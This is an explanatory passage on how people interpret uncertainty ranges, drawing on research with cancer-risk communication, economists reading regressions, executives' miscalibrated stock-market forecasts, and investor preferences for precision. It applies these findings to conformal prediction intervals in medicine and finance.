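A clinic might tell a man that his risk of bowel cancer is 9%, or that it is between 5% and 13%. The range expresses uncertainty about the probability itself, which decision researchers call ambiguity and many people dislike. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people typically prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, although neither bet has an obvious advantage.

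Paul Han and colleagues tested for the same reaction in *Communication of Uncertainty Regarding Individualized Cancer Risk Estimates* (2011). They showed 240 adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical personal risk of colorectal cancer, either as a single figure or with a confidence interval, in words or in a graphic. Participants who saw the interval worried more about cancer. The effect was stronger when the interval appeared in words, and among less optimistic people. In a second experiment with 135 people and more detailed displays, words and graphics had similar effects. Showing the uncertainty also reduced the influence of information comparing a person's risk with other people's.

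Han's participants reacted to invented risks, and the researchers measured worry and perceived risk, not whether anyone went for screening. Extra worry can be harmful, but it may also be a reasonable response to learning that a risk could be as high as 13%. The results show that a range can change how patients feel and that the way a clinic presents it matters, but they do not show that clinics should hide uncertainty.

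A conformal set for a diagnosis lists possible conditions rather than giving a range around a risk, such as a "5% to 13%" chance of bowel cancer. The list could frighten a patient in a different way. Without any probabilities, somebody who reads {naevus, melanoma} may well treat the two as equally likely.

This suggests that a service should not send patients the prediction set alone. If the service's records showed that 12 of the last 300 patients whose sets contained the same two diagnoses had melanoma, the doctor could tell the patient that. The patient would then know that the mole is probably harmless and why a specialist should still look at it.

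## How investors and financial professionals read ranges and forecasts

Investors mostly want to predict numbers, such as a fund's return, a company's earnings or the loss on a portfolio. For these, conformal prediction gives an interval instead of a list. Its usefulness depends on how investors read ranges and whether they will accept one wide enough to contain the true value. Researchers have studied both questions for decades, but with regression results, forecasts and ranges that people estimated themselves, so applying their findings to conformal intervals is an inference.

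### Economists and the scatter of individual outcomes

A regression can estimate how an outcome such as earnings changes with years of schooling. Its standard error measures how precisely the average effect is estimated, and its residual standard deviation measures how far individual outcomes scatter around the predicted average. A person deciding whether to stay in school another year needs the residual standard deviation, but economics journals mostly print the standard error. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, checked 111 articles with linear regressions in four leading journals and found the residual standard deviation in only 10.

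To test whether economists could work it out, they then sent a survey to 3,013 members of economics departments around the world, and 257 completed it. The published version is *The illusion of predictability* (2012).

The survey described an invented relation between a costly choice, X, and a payoff, Y, estimated from 1,000 observations. Each extra unit of X raised the payoff by 1.001 on average, with a standard error of 0.033. Individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 29 around the line, which respondents could calculate from the other figures. There were four questions:

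1. How much X does a person need to be 95% sure of a positive payoff? The average payoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or about 48, so the answer is about 47.
2. How much X does a person need to be 95% sure of a higher payoff than someone with no X? Both payoffs now vary, so the answer rises to about 67.
3. If X is 1, what is the chance that the payoff exceeds 0.936, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the average effect? It is about 51%, because 0.936 is almost in the middle of the scatter.
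4. If X is 1, what is the chance that the payoff exceeds 1.001? It is about 50%.

Of the economists who saw the usual statistics, 72% answered the first question with a number below 10, and most respondents thought any small positive amount would do. On the third question, 60% put the chance above 80%. Most economists got the last question right.

Other groups got either the usual statistics plus a scatter plot and the residual standard deviation, or the scatter plot alone. Soyer and Hogarth also ran every version with noisier data, in which X explained 25% of the variation in payoffs instead of 50%. The table shows the share of badly wrong answers, meaning those below 10 on the first two questions or above 80% on the third.

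| Material shown | Variation explained | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual statistics | 50% | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Statistics, plot and residual standard deviation | 50% | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Plot alone | 50% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Usual statistics | 25% | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Statistics, plot and residual standard deviation | 25% | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Plot alone | 25% | 7% | 15% | 7% |

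Economists with only the plot did far better and took about half as long, although many complained that nobody could answer the questions without the coefficients. Economists given both seem to have relied on the statistics and hardly looked at the plot. According to the published abstract, adding graphs did not help, but on the noisier data it noticeably reduced errors.

Only 9% of the people invited took part, and each percentage is based on 30 to 49 answers. Among those who saw statistics, 9 of the 16 financial economists (56%) answered accurately, compared with 35% of all respondents, so people who work with risk may do better. Seniority and frequent use of regression made no difference.

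Like the public in the boulder-sliding experiment, the economists mistook a precise average for a predictable outcome. A prediction interval would have made the calculation unnecessary. At X = 47, a 90% interval for the payoff runs from about 0 to 95, which shows that a positive payoff is likely but its size is very uncertain. A conformal interval would look much the same here, though its guarantee covers only the total share of misses, not how they divide between the two ends.

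### Two measures of volatility

Financial professionals usually describe uncertainty with volatility, the standard deviation of returns. Decision Science News' *We don't quite know what we are talking about when we talk about volatility* (2007) describes a question that Dan Goldstein and Nassim Taleb asked 87 finance professionals and students. A stock has an average return of zero and moves by 1% a day on average, up or down. Respondents had to give the daily and yearly standard deviations, assuming that returns follow a bell curve and a year has 256 trading days.

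When the average daily move is 1%, someone who mistakes that average for the standard deviation will put daily volatility at 1% and yearly volatility at 16%, since yearly volatility is daily volatility times the square root of 256. But a standard deviation squares the moves before averaging them, which gives large moves more weight. On a bell curve the average move is about 80% of the standard deviation, so daily volatility is actually 1.25% and yearly volatility is 20%. Goldstein and Taleb concluded that even professionals confuse the two measures and so underestimate risk.

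The confusion matters for anyone who builds an interval by hand. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is 2.06% for this stock. An analyst who uses 1% as the standard deviation would extend it only 1.645% each way. That interval would contain the daily return 81% of the time, so it would miss almost twice as often as intended.

The question is a little artificial, because professionals normally get volatility from software and seldom have to convert it from an average move. A conformal interval needs no conversion, since its endpoints are returns that the procedure sets from past errors, but the reader still has to accept its width.

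### Executives' ranges for the stock market

For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) surveyed American executives, most of them chief financial officers, in 40 quarterly surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. They asked the executives to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Respondents also gave a figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and another they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% range.

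The researchers collected 13,346 of these ranges. Only 36% contained the actual return.

| Period | Return below the range | Return inside | Return above the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All surveys | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Quarters when investors expected more volatility than usual | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |
| Quarters when investors expected less | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |

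The executives' ranges were too narrow, an error psychologists call overprecision. Returns fell above and below the ranges about equally often, whereas over-optimism alone would have put most of the misses below.

Thousands of executives forecast the same few market years, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of executives. Allowing for this, the researchers put the standard error of the 36% figure at about 8 percentage points, so the figure is still far below 80%. Only 5% to 8% of the people contacted replied to a typical survey, but the researchers found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to respond.

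Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain why executives' forecast ranges are too narrow. Researchers asked survey respondents how many years $1 would take to reach $1 million if it doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% guessed between 19 and 21. Those who guessed badly did not give narrower market ranges. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more, though the data don't establish that overprecision was the cause.

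Experience did little to correct executives' poorly calibrated ranges. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 14,800 forecasts from executives who answered repeatedly. The average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%, but only 31.5% of the ranges contained the outcome, and only 24% of those given since late 2011 did. In the first survey of 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the outcome.

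After a miss, executives widened their next range by about 2 points, from an average width of 12.3 points. The increase was 3 points after their first miss and had disappeared by their ninth. Executives who started with the most overprecise ranges adjusted them least. Boutros and colleagues show that this is roughly how a Bayesian with a strong prior would behave, because one surprising year does little to change a firm belief that the market is calm.

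Stock analysts' forecasts are harder to judge. Du and Budescu (2018, *How (Over) Confident Are Financial Analysts?*) counted how often a company's actual earnings per share fell between the lowest and highest forecasts. Fordham University reports a rate of about 70% across more than 4,700 companies and 6,000 analysts, but 39% for the 34 analysts who followed Starbucks in fiscal 2014. According to the CFA Institute (2018), the rate was about 45% when the researchers grouped forecasts into 100-day periods and about 35% with 50-day periods.

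Unlike the executives, these analysts did not state a coverage rate, so there is no target to compare with the results. How often the actual result falls between the lowest and highest forecasts also depends on the number of forecasts. If the actual result were exchangeable with the forecasts, it would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so it would fall within that range one time in three with two analysts and nine times in 11 with ten. Low rates in short periods may partly reflect how few forecasts each period contains.

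### Why a correct interval can look uselessly wide

The executives' average range for the coming year ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns on the index ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

Executives' forecasts had no power to predict the next year's return, and a statistical model would probably do only slightly better. A calibrated 80% interval from such a model would therefore be nearly as wide as the historical one, perhaps somewhat narrower in calm periods. It would be almost three times as wide as the range an executive would have given. An executive who saw it could reasonably conclude that they had been overconfident, but they could also conclude that the model is no good.

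The repeated misses suggest the second reaction would be common. The average range would have had to grow by about 28 points to match history, but a miss added only 2. However, the forecasters had to wait a year to learn whether each forecast was right, and the survey question didn't show them how much returns had varied in the past. A service that showed this might get a better response.

A finance chief who believes the average range will plan the company's borrowing as if there were a one-in-ten chance of a fall of more than 2.7%. In the historical data, one year in ten had a fall of 13.4% or more.

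### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Even people with no view of their own often prefer a narrow range to a correct one. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of unknown quantities, such as the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. About 90% of respondents judged 140–150 a better estimate than 50–300, even though they had been told the answer was 159, which only the wider range contains.

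Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure a range's error as the distance from its midpoint to the true value, divided by its width. The error is 14/10, or 1.4, for 140–150 and 16/250, or about 0.06, for 50–300. The wide range is much more accurate by this measure, but it is so uninformative that most people prefer a more precise range even if it misses the true value.

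Their preference for the narrow range makes sense if they only want a rough number. The midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, are about equally far from the truth, and the narrow range is more precise. The ends of the range matter more to someone who has to prepare for a bad outcome, such as a bank setting aside money for losses.

The conflict with a coverage target is clear with the fund described earlier, whose forecast return for next month was 0.8% with a 90% interval from −3.3% to 4.9%. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, narrower ranges around the same forecast would do this well:

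| Range for next month's return | Width in percentage points | Share of months in which it contains the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% to 1.3% | 1.0 | 16% |
| −0.2% to 1.8% | 2.0 | 31% |
| −1.2% to 2.8% | 4.0 | 58% |
| −3.3% to 4.9% | 8.2 | 90% |

Suppose the fund returns 1.9%. The narrowest range misses by 1.1 times its width, a smaller relative miss than 140–150 in the United Nations question, so on that evidence most people would prefer it to the 90% interval. But it contains the return only about one month in six. It also lies entirely above the 0.2% that cash pays, which makes the fund look certain to beat cash when the chance is about 60%.

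An analyst whose clients favor precise forecasts has good reason to offer a narrow range. Yaniv and Foster (1997) point out in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that listeners appreciate a precise forecast as soon as they hear it but find out whether it was accurate only later, if at all.

The same paper tested the people who produce ranges. In one study, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the right answer 43% of the time. In another, 44 students at the University of Chicago chose whatever level of precision they felt comfortable with, as if a friend had asked, and the width of their ranges was not detectably different. This suggests that people use a range to hint at the likely size of the error, not to mark limits that the right answer should rarely fall outside. If readers interpret ranges the same way, an honest 95% interval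 may make the forecaster seem much less certain than they meant to convey.

Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much each person would have had to widen their ranges to reach 95% coverage. This is almost the conformal method that divides each error by an estimate of the typical error, here the person's own stated width. The median factor was 17. Widened that much, a range of 25,000 to 30,000 feet for the height of Mount Everest would run from 15,000 feet below sea level to 70,000 feet above it. The widened ranges would reach 95% coverage but be too wide to use.

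Expertise may not reduce overconfidence much. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) notes that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time, and that earlier findings were mixed on whether experts are less overconfident than novices.

### When investors prefer a range to a single number

Investors do not always want the most precise forecast. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, studied companies' forecasts of their own earnings, which may be a single figure or a range. In 11 years of forecasts, companies with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range.

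In three experiments, Du and colleagues examined how investors judge forecasts of differing precision. Participants liked slightly imprecise forecasts best, and their preference weakened as the range grew wider. The researchers propose that investors first consider whether a single number or a range suits the subject, then look for the most precise range that still seems reasonable. A single figure for a young biotechnology company's earnings, for example, might seem falsely exact, while a range from a large loss to a large profit would be no help.

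On this account, investors want as much precision as the information justifies and no more. A well-built conformal interval is meant to provide this, because its width is based on the errors the model has made. But readers decide for themselves how much precision is reasonable. If they think of the stock market as the surveyed executives did, they will find an interval of the right width too vague and one that misses most of the time about right.

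Preferring narrow ranges can also be sensible when the forecaster chooses the width. *Don't Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts* examines companies' forecasts of their own investment spending. Companies that gave a single figure were less accurate than those that gave a range, but among companies that gave ranges, those with narrower ranges were more accurate. Readers of these forecasts would therefore be right to trust a narrow range more than a wide one, but not to trust a single figure more than a range. The width of a conformal interval also indicates how accurate a forecast is likely to be if it varies with the expected error, but not if it is the same every month.

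A fan chart shows ranges of several widths, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one. Central banks use fan charts to publish inflation forecasts, with bands that get lighter on either side of the most likely path. A conformal procedure can produce one by using several error rates with the same calibration cases, since a lower error rate never gives a narrower interval. The four ranges for the fund's return would make up one month of such a chart. A reader who wants a precise forecast could look at the darkest band and still see the 90% range.

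The economists did well with a scatter plot only when they had nothing else to go on. That is some reason to expect that a picture of the spread would help, but a fan chart usually comes with a headline figure. Readers might remember the figure and ignore the bands, as many of the economists ignored the plot.

A range also leaves out what a forecaster can't put into numbers. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, found that the tone of stock analysts' reports helps predict the errors in the analysts' numerical forecasts and how they will later revise them. An investor who replaced the report with an interval built around the analyst's number would lose the information in its tone.

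### Experiments with model intervals

Experiments that give investors, analysts or loan officers a model's intervals and measure their decisions seem to be very rare, and there may be none with conformal intervals. Finance lacks even an equivalent of the small study of cardiologists. Hullman and colleagues name finance alongside medicine as a field that wants measures of uncertainty, but the human experiments supporting their account of how decision makers use sets involved labelling images.

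The existing research doesn't show how investors respond to a model's intervals when their own money is at stake. The executives produced their own ranges and never responded to a model's. The people who preferred 140–150 had no money at stake and already knew the right answer when they chose. An investor has to use an interval before the outcome is known. After losing money, investors might learn to value wide intervals, or they might learn to ignore intervals, since a range that includes both gains and losses nearly every month rarely points to a particular trade.

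Loan officers care most about whether the borrower will repay. As with a yes-or-no diagnosis, a prediction set that contains both answers doesn't tell them how likely a default is, and that probability could determine the interest rate or whether to lend at all.

Some systems act on intervals without a person reading them. *ARTEMIS* (2026) describes a model that forecasts market returns, builds conformal intervals around the forecasts and uses them to choose a portfolio. The portfolio maximises expected return minus a penalty proportional to its variance, with both quantities approximated from the intervals. This avoids the problem of people dismissing intervals for being too wide, but the portfolio choice can still rely on an interval for more information than it contains.

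Forecasts with the same interval can have different variances. If the fund's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval of 4.1 points either side of the forecast corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the typical error in months when the return falls outside the interval is about 5 points. If crashes raised that typical error to 10 points, the interval and its coverage could stay the same, but the standard deviation would be about 3.7 points and the variance more than twice as large. An optimiser that assumed a bell curve would then put too much money into the fund.
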